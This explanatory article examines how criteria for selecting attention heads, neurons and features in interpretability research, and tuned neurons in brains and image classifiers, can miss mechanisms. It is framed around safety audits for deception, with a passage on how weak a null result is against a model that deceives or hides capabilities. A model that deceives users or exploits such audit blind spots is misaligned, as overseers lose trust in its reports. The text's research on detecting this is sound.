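# How the Criteria Used to Find Components in Language Models Can Miss Mechanisms That Matter for Safety

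## How researchers choose which parts of a model to study

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by working out what its parts do. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. Even GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model that researchers still use as a test subject, has 144 attention heads (one kind of part, explained below). Qwen3-4B has 1,152, and both models have many more neurons. Instead of studying every part closely, researchers use a score to choose a few and then explain those.

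The choice matters for safety because developers hope to use this research to check whether a model deceives its users or hides what it can do. Researchers never look closely at the parts that score too low to be selected.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components and ask what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept, such as deception, and look for components that correspond to it. Both approaches require researchers to decide which components to study.

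### The parts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the stream is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added. At the end, the model gives each token $y$ in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which is the dot product of the final stream with that token's own vector $u_y$. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each part added to the logit.

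An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It gives each position *j* a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to one. It takes from that position a value vector $v_j$, computed from the stream there, and multiplies it by the head's output matrix $W_O$. The head's write from position *j* is

$$o_j = \alpha_j W_O v_j$$

and its direct contribution to the score of output token *y* is

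$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot o_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that two separable circuits produce this write. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key", the vectors whose match sets $\alpha_j$) determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what it writes. "Reads" and "writes" are shorthand for these matrix operations.

A head can attend strongly to a token and still contribute almost nothing to the score of the right answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with two heads that both read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on those words, but the vector it writes is at right angles to the vector for "Yuki", so its contribution to the score of "Yuki", $\phi$, is about zero. Head B puts a weight of only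 0.08 there but contributes 1.3, which multiplies the odds of "Yuki" by about 3.7 relative to any token whose score doesn't change. Ranking the heads by attention would select A, even though B contributes more to the right answer.

The formula for $\phi$ measures only a head's direct effect on the output. It misses the indirect effect a head has when it writes something that a later layer uses. The size of this omission varies. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the output of twenty heads in Qwen3-4B that help the model label sentences after a few examples. Only about a third of the heads' effect reached the output directly, and the rest went through later heads and neurons. The plain dot product also ignores the normalization that models apply to the stream before the final step, which causes a smaller problem of scale.

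Neurons are in the other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each position, a neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that number. Researchers say that the neuron "fires" when the number is large. Single neurons are hard to use to explain a model because many fire on several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A network can do this if few of the concepts are active at once.

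Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo this. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features from a very large dictionary, then rebuild the state from them. A transcoder works similarly, but it reconstructs a layer's output instead of its input. This lets researchers link features before and after the layer into a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce some behavior.

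Whatever score researchers use, they can only pick features that are in the dictionary, so some selection happens before they look at it. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite a finding that SAEs trained on general web-style text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat text have one.

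### Four ways to test a part

The bluntest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. Setting the contribution to zero may disrupt later layers that rely on its usual value, so many studies substitute an average. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this method to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It averaged each attention head's output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so the average kept information about the grammar but not about which name played which role.

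If ablating a component breaks the behavior, the component was necessary on those prompts with everything else in place. Ablation does not show what the component computes, and the result can depend on which average replaces the component. When Gao and Gao replaced all heads outside their circuit with averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. When they used averages over matching prompts, the same test clearly distinguished the circuit from both.

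Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying a state from a working run into a corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behavior, while the reverse ("noising") tests whether it is necessary.

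Their toy example shows that a researcher who patches one component at a time, in only one direction, can miss two of three components without making any experimental error. Suppose component C produces the output and needs both A and B to do it. Denoising A alone changes nothing because B is still corrupted, and denoising B alone fails for the same reason. Denoising therefore finds only C, while noising finds all three. If C instead needs *either* A or B, noising finds only C and denoising finds all three.

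Patching also traces only what differs between the prompts. For example, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" both call for a country, so patching between them does not reveal what makes the model answer with a country at all.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can cause the behavior, but the model may not use it to produce that behavior without steering, especially if the added signal was far stronger than any that occurs naturally. To address this, Gao and Gao match the steering strength to the model's own signal and compare the results with those from random directions of equal length.

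A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal state. Probes take little compute, and they show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on states with no causal connection to the output, and recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses. Probes also need labeled examples, so they find only properties that researchers already thought to look for.

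### The anatomy of a selection criterion

A selection criterion has five parts: test data, an observable (the thing measured), a score computed from it, a cut-off, and some form of validation. The definition of an induction head in Olsson, Elhage and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is a good example. The test data are repeated sequences of random tokens. The definition has two observables: the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. The definition doesn't specify how strong these effects must be, so a study that uses it has to choose a cut-off, such as the top 20 heads, the top 2%, or every head above a threshold. Researchers usually validate the selection by ablating the chosen heads to see whether the model gets worse at something.

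Any part of a selection criterion can cause researchers to miss components, most plainly the cut-off. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against scores that record only whether the model's top answer changed. When many components each contribute a little, none may change the answer by itself, so all of them look unimportant. Probabilities can also mislead, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

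The observable matters most for the cases that follow, and there are three main choices.

| Observable | For an attention head | For a neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads or fires on | Where it attends | The texts that activate it most |
| What it writes | $o_j$, or its projection $\phi_j$ | The direction it adds to the stream |
| What changes without it | The effect of ablating or patching it | The same |

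A *surface criterion* uses only the first row, or a label derived from it. Examples are scores that rise when a head attends to the token the model then produces, and descriptions of features that language models write from the texts that activate those features. Surface criteria are appealing partly because they take little compute. One run of the model records where every head attends, while an exact removal test needs a new run for each component, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of features. Saving compute is a weaker reason to ignore what heads write, though, because Gema and colleagues also compute $\phi$ for all heads in a single run.

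Removal effects are closer to what researchers want to know, but removing components one at a time can miss mechanisms spread across many of them. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B individually, and none changed the model's preference for the right label by more than 0.12 nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). Removing a certain 24 of them together changed it by 1.90 nats. This is a *distributed mechanism*, in which many components act jointly and none has a large effect alone.

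### Misses, false hits and recall

In a hypothetical model with 1,000 attention heads, 20 do a particular job. A criterion selects 12 heads, and 9 of them do that job.

| | Does the job | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 9 | 3 (false hits) |
| Not selected | 11 (misses) | 977 |

Precision is the share of selected heads that are correct, which is 9/12, or 0.75. Recall is the share of correct heads that the criterion selected, which is 9/20, or 0.45.

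In practice, precision is easier to estimate than recall, because a researcher can test each of the 12 selected heads and discard any that don't matter. Estimating recall requires knowing how many heads matter in total (20 here), including those nobody selected. Testing the other 988 one at a time would still miss heads that matter only in combination, and there are far too many combinations to test.

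Tan, Maynard and colleagues write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) that they know of no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers can measure recall, however, in models built so that their circuits are known in advance. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers trained to follow a given circuit while keeping weights that resemble those of ordinary models. On 16 such test cases, Tan and colleagues' own method reached a median score of 0.946 for ranking true connections above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that such figures may not carry over to naturally trained models. Even the circuit treated as the correct answer can depend on the method of ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*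 (2024) reports for toy models.

A deeper problem is that "the 20 heads that do the job" may not be a fixed set. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched one sentence at a time for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to match verbs to their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it, which would mean that recall can only be measured on a particular set of prompts.

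Ablation can show that a criterion found some of a mechanism without showing that it found all of it. Suppose that removing the 12 selected heads drops the model's accuracy on the task from 90% to 15%. Accuracy could fall just as far whether the mechanism consists of nine of those heads or of those nine and 11 others that the criterion missed, because a mechanism that needs all its parts breaks when it loses about half of them. The experiment leaves the 11 missed heads in place, so it can't reveal that they are part of the mechanism.

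Testing on fresh prompts of the same kind does little to reveal heads that the original search missed. Gao and Gao chose each set of heads on one sample of prompts and confirmed it on another, which is good practice because it weeds out heads selected by chance. Their circuit for Qwen3-4B initially had 79 heads, found on prompts with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". When they switched to real words such as "animal" and "food", a new search added 110 more. Although these heads attended in the same way on the original prompts, they had little effect there.

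A better check is to keep the selected components and ablate everything else. If performance falls short, the selection may have missed something. The 79 heads alone kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label, so some components were clearly missing. A good result is harder to interpret because some heads push against the right answer, and a circuit that lacks half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones can look complete. The model may also have two parallel routes to the answer, in which case one of them passes the test by itself.

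Wang and colleagues designed a stricter test for this reason. If a circuit is complete, removing any group of its heads should reduce performance equally in the circuit and in the full model. Their circuit of 26 heads, which reproduced 87% of the full model's performance, passed this test when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. They then searched for the groups whose removal would produce the largest gap between the two. Some produced a gap of 3.09, compared with an original score of 3.56, which showed that something outside the circuit was contributing to the full model's performance.

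### What a null result is worth

Theמ statement "we found no deception mechanism" in a safety audit can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has such a mechanism. If the search would find it 45% of the time when it was there, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 5.8%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%.

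An auditor does not need to find every component, and nine heads out of 20 are enough to alert them. If each head had an independent 45% chance of selection, the chance of missing all 20 would be about six in a million, but misses are unlikely to be independent. A criterion that selects heads for copying will miss every head in a mechanism that never copies, even if the criterion worked well on copying tasks.

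Sharkey and colleagues reasonably argue that a method may still be useful if it flags both mechanisms that cause deception and features that merely recognize it, even if it cannot tell them apart, because people can sort through the false hits afterwards. Sorting cannot recover mechanisms the method misses, and past work gives little basis for estimating how many those are. The same review observes that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Deception is not a simple task like completing a sentence with "Mary", and nobody has a list of the true components behind deception in a real model that could be used to count the misses.

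## Tuned and untuned neurons in brains and image classifiers

Long before language models existed, neuroscientists had to choose which neurons to study because they could record only a small fraction of those in a brain. They concentrated on neurons that responded clearly and repeatably to something the experimenter controlled, such as the angle of a bar or the pitch of a tone. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have argued in several studies that this criterion misses neurons that carry information about what an animal perceives and does. Others have examined the same question in artificial networks that classify images, where they can silence any neuron and measure what happens.

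### Tuning curves

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To measure a neuron's tuning curve, an experimenter presents each stimulus many times, counts the spikes that follow, and plots the average count against the stimulus. A neuron in the auditory cortex might average ten spikes after a tone of 4 kHz and two after any other tone, which gives a curve with a clear peak. Neuroscientists call such a neuron tuned, and call a neuron with a flat curve untuned.

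This method has produced some of the best-known findings in the field, including those of five Nobel laureates. Hubel and Wiesel used it in 1959 to show that certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges in a particular part of the visual field. John O'Keefe found place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, and Edvard and May-Britt Moser found grid cells, which fire at locations that form a hexagonal pattern.

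*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) attributes the historical focus on clearly tuned neurons partly to technical limits on recording. Researchers also focus on these neurons because they are convenient to study. According to *The Computational Lens* (2023), a thesis on physics and neuroscience, place and grid cells attract so much research because they are among the few neurons deep in the brain that still have clear receptive fields (the range of stimuli that makes a neuron fire).

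Tuning is a surface criterion because it depends only on what makes a neuron fire, not on what its spikes do to the rest of the brain. It also leaves out information that averaging removes, such as spike timing. If a neuron fires ten evenly spaced spikes after one tone and ten spikes in quick bursts after another, its spike count is the same for both, so its tuning curve is flat.

### Sampling bias

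Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in 2005 that the standard picture of the primary visual cortex came from a biased sample of neurons. An electrode detects large neurons more easily than small ones, and detects a neuron only if it fires. Experimenters often moved the electrode while showing bars or gratings until a neuron responded, then recorded from it. A neuron that fired rarely, or only to other kinds of images, was unlikely to be recorded.

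If electrodes pick up tuned neurons more often than untuned ones, a brain area can seem much more tuned than it is. Suppose that 40 of the 100 neurons in an area are tuned, and that electrodes pick up 80% of the tuned neurons and 20% of the others. The sample will contain 32 tuned neurons and 12 untuned ones, so the area will appear to be 73% tuned instead of 40%.

Imaging methods reduce this bias because they record most of the neurons in a patch of tissue at once. *Network Analysis of Murine Cortical Dynamics Implicates Untuned Neurons* (Levy et al., 2020) cites estimates that 20% to 50% of pyramidal neurons (the main excitatory type) in the mouse primary visual cortex are untuned, depending on the layer. Some cortical neurons, which Discover Magazine's *Silent Neurons* compares to dark matter, do not fire at all during an experiment.

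Whether a neuron counts as tuned or untuned depends on the stimuli in the experiment. A neuron that is untuned to gratings may be tuned to faces, and testing a wider range of stimuli would then be enough to find it. Neurons that would contribute even if their tuning curves were flat for every stimulus are the more serious challenge to tuning as a criterion.

### How an untuned neuron can help

A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and neurons with common inputs tend to vary together. Because of this shared variation, an untuned neuron can improve a population code, in which the joint activity of many neurons carries the information.

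Take two neurons and two stimuli. Neuron A's average response differs between the stimuli by one standard deviation of its noise. Neuron B's average response is the same for both. The noise in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.8. The squared discriminability,

$$d'^2 = \Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu ,$$

measures how well the best weighted sum of the responses separates the stimuli. Here $\Delta\mu$ lists each neuron's change in average response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. For A alone, $d'^2$ is 1. For the pair,

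$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad d'^2 = \frac{1}{1 - 0.64} \approx 2.78 .$$

The best weighted sum is $A - 0.8B$. B's response alone gives no information about the stimulus, but it indicates how much of A's response on that trial is noise. Subtracting $0.8B$ removes 64% of the noise variance. If the stimuli are equally likely and the noise is normally distributed, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

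Most pairs of cortical neurons have correlations much weaker than 0.8. At a correlation of 0.1, adding B would raise $d'^2$ by only 1%. Weak correlations can still matter in a large population. Suppose 100 tuned neurons each shift by one standard deviation, 100 untuned neurons do not shift, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1 that comes from a single common source. The tuned neurons alone reach a $d'^2$ of about 9.2, because averaging them cancels their private noise but leaves the common noise. With the untuned neurons added, the common noise can be estimated and subtracted, which raises $d'^2$ to about 58. Removing any one untuned neuron would lower this by less than 1%, so a study that removed neurons individually would probably overlook them too.

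Noise correlation can also reduce information. If B shifted by one standard deviation in the same direction as A, the pair would have a $d'^2$ of 2 with independent noise but only 1.11 with a noise correlation of 0.8. Whether noise correlations help therefore depends on how they relate to the neurons' tuning.

A neuron can also have a flat tuning curve because it has mixed selectivity, meaning that its response depends on a combination of variables. Suppose an animal must go after a low tone and wait after a high one under rule 1, and do the opposite under rule 2.

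| Rule | Tone | Correct response | Firing rate of neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Go | 10 |
| 1 | High | Wait | 0 |
| 2 | Low | Wait | 0 |
| 2 | High | Go | 10 |

Neuron C averages 5 for low tones, for high tones, and under each rule, so both of its tuning curves are flat. Yet its firing rate gives the correct response every time. Two clearly tuned neurons, one for the tone and one for the rule, could not replace it if the next neuron only took a weighted sum of their responses. For any weights, the sums in the two "go" rows add up to the same total as those in the two "wait" rows, so no threshold can put both "go" rows above both "wait" rows.

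Fusi, Miller and Rigotti generalized this argument in 2016. There are 16 ways to divide the four situations in the table between "go" and "wait". A weighted sum of the two tuned neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding neuron C makes all 16 possible. Mixed selectivity lets the same population support more behaviors. Rigotti and colleagues had reported evidence for it in 2013 from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. After removing each neuron's selectivity for a feature of the task, they could still decode that feature from the population. Barrett and colleagues cite this study, among others, on the value of ambiguously tuned neurons.

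### Evidence from animals

In *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) used arrays of electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of primates to test the idea that correlations between neurons matter. The animals had to remember a location, and the researchers trained a linear decoder to read it from the neurons' activity. Correlations helped or harmed the decoder depending on the size of the group of neurons and the tuning of its members, as the calculations above suggest. When the researchers searched for small groups that performed nearly as well as the best possible, the groups often included neurons with poor selectivity for the location. These neurons improved decoding by changing the correlations within the group.

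Joel Zylberberg used recordings from mice in the Allen Brain Observatory, a public data set, to propose that untuned neurons contribute to vision in the same way. Levy and colleagues found some support for this in mouse visual cortex. They mapped which neurons' activity rose and fell together while the mice viewed moving gratings, and untuned neurons held central positions in the map. A central position does not establish that a neuron influences the others, because common input could produce the same pattern.

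Untuned neurons can also carry information individually. In *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019) trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port after a 4 kHz tone and to hold back after six other tones. The rats responded to 88% of target tones and 7% of the others. Inactivating either the auditory cortex or a frontal area called FR2 impaired their performance, which suggests that both areas were involved. The researchers then recorded 103 neurons in the auditory cortex and 74 in FR2. They classed a neuron as responsive if its average firing rate changed significantly after tones or ramped steadily during the trial. Sixty percent of the neurons met neither criterion.

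The researchers looked at the intervals between spikes instead. For each neuron, they estimated how common each interval length was after target tones and after other tones. Their decoder began each trial with a 50% probability that the tone was the target and updated that probability after every interval using Bayes' rule. Small differences can therefore add up. If intervals of 70 milliseconds were 1.2 times as common after the target as after other tones, one such interval would raise the probability to 55%, and five would raise it to 71%. In one neuron in the auditory cortex, intervals between 50 and 100 milliseconds indicated the target, while shorter and longer ones indicated another tone. An average firing rate would hide much of this pattern.

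Adding together the counts for the two brain areas gives the following totals.

| | Recorded | Carried information about the tone | Carried information about the rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 70 | 39 | 43 |
| Untuned | 107 | 28 | 32 |

Responsive neurons were about twice as likely as untuned ones to carry information about the tone, so selecting for responsiveness had some value. But it would have found only 39 of the 67 informative neurons, a recall of 58%. The other 28 were untuned, and chance cannot explain them, since only about five of the 107 untuned neurons would pass the 5% significance threshold by luck.

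Groups that contained more untuned neurons also predicted the rats' mistakes better. When the rats answered correctly, the intervals of different untuned neurons in FR2 came to indicate the same kind of tone soon after it played. This did not happen when the rats made errors. Insanally and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they classed as unresponsive might respond to other sounds or in other tasks.

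They also analyzed data from an earlier experiment in which rats had to switch between two rules. The original researchers had selected neurons whose firing rates before each sound reflected the current rule, and had set aside the rest. The intervals between spikes carried more information about the rule in the neurons they had set aside than in the ones they had selected.

The link to errors makes it more plausible that the brain uses this information, but this evidence is all correlational. Toth, Sidleck and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, came closer to a causal test. They recorded 1,327 neurons in the auditory cortex of 14 mice that learned to lick after one of two tones and then had to learn the opposite. The number of untuned neurons rose by about a quarter in the period when performance improved fastest.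 After the reversal, decoding during this period was best from mixed groups in which 50% to 70% of the neurons were untuned. Groups of mainly tuned neurons did best early in learning.

When the researchers used light to silence the inputs from the secondary motor cortex, the firing-rate modulation of untuned neurons changed by 132%, compared with 18% for tuned neurons. The mice also had difficulty learning the reversal. These results suggest that untuned neurons are involved in relearning, but silencing the inputs also affected tuned neurons and may have had effects that the recordings did not capture. *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity* (2024), a related study of rodents, warns that such experiments can be hard to control and interpret.

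Other work questions whether sharp tuning is the best sign that a neuron is informative. *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex* (Sun and Barbour, 2017) attributes a population's accuracy to how much its neurons fire. Whether a neuron's firing rate is informative can also change within seconds. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024) reports that prefrontal neurons repeatedly stopped encoding a remembered cue in their firing rates. During these lapses, the pattern of which neurons tended to fire together still carried information about the cue.

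### Place cells in networks that do not navigate

A criterion can also select neurons that do not have the function it suggests. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, applied the standard criteria for spatial cells to networks that had only learned to recognize objects in photographs. They fed the networks images from 289 locations in a simulated room, with 24 viewing directions at each location. They then looked for units (artificial neurons) that met the criteria for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells (which respond to nearby walls).

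Many units in VGG-16, a standard image network, met these criteria, and many responded to both place and direction. Even untrained networks with random weights contained such units. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) extended the search for grid cells from navigation networks to one that classified small images. An image classifier does not navigate, so a place-like response is weak evidence that a unit exists for navigation.

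Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the units' activity to predict the camera's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall. The decoders worked well on locations they had not seen, even after training on only 30% of the room. The researchers then ranked the units by how strongly they met the spatial criteria, excluded the highest-scoring ones, and trained new decoders on the rest. Performance barely fell, even when they excluded a large share of these units. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect.

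For decoding location, then, the criterion was no better than random choice. Luo and colleagues conclude that place cells and similar types may be superfluous to spatial cognition. That goes further than the experiment supports, because they retrained the decoder each time they removed units, and the neurons that receive signals from an animal's place cells might not be able to adjust so easily. The image networks also processed separate snapshots, whereas an animal can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements (path integration). *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) interprets grid cells as an accurate code for path integration within biological constraints. Experiments on networks that never do path integration cannot settle whether that interpretation is right.

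### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Experimenters can rarely remove a single neuron from a living brain and measure the effect on behavior. In an image classifier, they can do this for every unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this to test whether selective units matter more than others. They borrowed a measure from neuroscience, the class-selectivity index:

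$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity over all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

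A unit with a low index can still be informative. CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A unit that averages 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle distinguishes the two groups perfectly, but its index is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated their tests with mutual information, which also measures information about several classes. They found similar results.

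They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each network, they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on new images. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the output of one filter applied across the image. If selective units were more important, setting them to zero should have reduced performance more.

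Removing more selective units did not do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers. The ImageNet network also showed no extra damage from removing selective units.

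These results may mean that selectivity is unimportant, or that several units in the network do the same job, so removing one has little effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that researchers who removed groups of units together found evidence that selectivity could be beneficial. This supports the second explanation in at least some cases.

Leavitt and Morcos approached the problem differently by changing how much selectivity networks learned in the first place. During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce a number called the loss. They added a term to it:

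$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. They left the output layer alone, since it has to distinguish the classes. The following results are for three standard image networks.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
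|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5% |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Accuracy for ResNet18 declined significantly even at the smallest reward and collapsed to about 25% at the largest.

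A network could avoid the penalty by spreading selectivity across units, for example by using one unit for "cat plus dog" and another for "cat minus dog". Neither would respond only to cats, but their sum would. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. This sum became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it changed little. The networks had therefore become less selective overall, although the best weighted sums were still more selective than individual units.

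This is strong evidence that image networks can perform well without many class-selective units. It is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary network relies on its class-selective units, because a network trained under the penalty may learn a different solution. Investigators still have to test the particular trained model they want to understand.

The importance of a unit can also change during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes over the ImageNet training images). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but remained high in the final part. Removing selective units from most of the early and middle parts did more damage in the first epochs than later.

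Ranadive and colleagues also applied a strong selectivity penalty to the early and middle parts of the network at different times in training. Networks that had the penalty from the start learned significantly less well. When it began after just one epoch, they performed almost as well as normal networks. The researchers conclude that many of the selective units in a finished network are left over from early training, when they served a purpose. A researcher could therefore describe such a unit's response correctly and still be wrong about what it now contributes.

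### Tuned neurons that matter, and information that goes unused

Tuning can still matter. In the final part of the fully trained ResNet-50s, Ranadive and colleagues found that removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones. How much selective units seem to matter also depends on how researchers measure damage. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed units and measured the accuracy drop for the worst-affected class, rather than the drop in overall accuracy. By this measure, selectivity had a weak but significant correlation with damage, about 0.22 in absolute value. Some selective units were critical for recognizing one class, while many were unimportant. Overall accuracy can hide these effects because accuracy on other classes sometimes rises and offsets the loss.

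Simpler kinds of tuning may be better guides to a unit's importance. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which removing units strongly tuned to edge orientation harmed image classification more than removing weakly tuned units. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar pattern for units selective for linguistic features. But when other researchers removed a "sentiment neuron" from a language network, the effects on performance were mixed. Whether tuning predicts importance seems to depend on the property, the layer and the task.

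In a separate position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that an image of what excites a neuron can encourage readers to assume that the image represents everything the neuron responds to, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. All three assumptions need evidence. The same is true when researchers describe a language-model neuron by the texts that activate it most.

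Researchers can also study patterns across many units instead of single neurons. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared single neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which the units' joint activity varies most. The most important components accounted for more of the network's behavior than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. This result favors describing AlexNet by patterns across units, but in other networks, the directions along which activity varies most may not be important.

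Like probes, decoders of population codes may find information that goes unused. In the example with neurons A and B, $d'^2$ rises from 1 to 2.78 only if a later neuron subtracts 0.8 times B's response from A's. If the later neuron adds the two responses instead, $d'^2$ falls to 0.28, which is worse than with A alone. If it receives input only from A, B has no effect. An experimenter's decoder would find the same information in all three cases, just as a probe might find a future word in a language model that does not use it to plan.

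*Much Easier Said Than Done* studied the image networks AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. It found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes ranked as most important and those whose removal damaged performance. Selectivity predicted the damage from removing groups of units better when combined with the units' average activity. The probes probably worked as well as they did because the network used some of the units they ranked highly.

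## Retrieval heads found by matching tokens

Researchers can measure both where an attention head reads and what it writes, so they can check whether a criterion based on reading misses heads that matter. They have done this most thoroughly for retrieval heads, which bring information from a long text into the model's answer.

Much of this work uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that the needle answers.

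### The copying score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for heads that copy. One of their needles recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. They checked every head each time the model generated a token of its answer. Let $y_t$ be the token generated at step *t*, $x_j$ the token at position *j* of the input, and $j^*$ the position where the head's attention is highest. The head counts as copying at that step if

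$$j^* \in \text{needle} \quad \text{and} \quad x_{j^*} = y_t .$$

For example, a head copies "sandwich" if it attends most to that word in the needle just as the model generates "sandwich". The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head *h* copied and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. "Copying" is too strong a term, because neither condition measures whether the head's output affected the model's choice of token.

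The researchers ran about 600 tests on each model, varying the needle, its position and the length of the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Across models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed.
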